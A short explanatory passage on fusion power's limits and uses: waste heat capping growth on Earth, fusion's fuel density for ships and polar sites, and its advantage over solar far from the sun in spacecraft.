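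Waste heat would keep fusion from taking growth on Earth much further. Steam plants generating 6,000 terawatts of electricity would release about 15,000 terawatts of heat, or 29 watts per square meter of the planet's surface, compared with the roughly 4 watts per square meter trapped by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. An economy that large would have to move into space or stop growing, whichever source it used.

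Fusion's compactness is an advantage where there is no room for solar panels, as on a large ship, or no sunlight, as in a polar winter. The Kleinman Center's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* gives the energy in deuterium-tritium fuel as about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, ten million times that of fossil fuels. A ship could therefore carry years of fuel, though the reactor would still be heavy. Fission reactors already power submarines and icebreakers, so a fusion design for ships, such as *Yinsen*, would have to beat both fission and solar.

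Fusion's advantage over solar is clearest far from the sun. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so a panel near Jupiter receives about 1/27 as much as one near Earth, and a panel near Neptune about 1/900. "A History of the Future" uses fusion in space, which is sensible for this reason. But a spacecraft's reactor would have to be light and get rid of its waste heat without air or water. Small fission reactors have already run in orbit.
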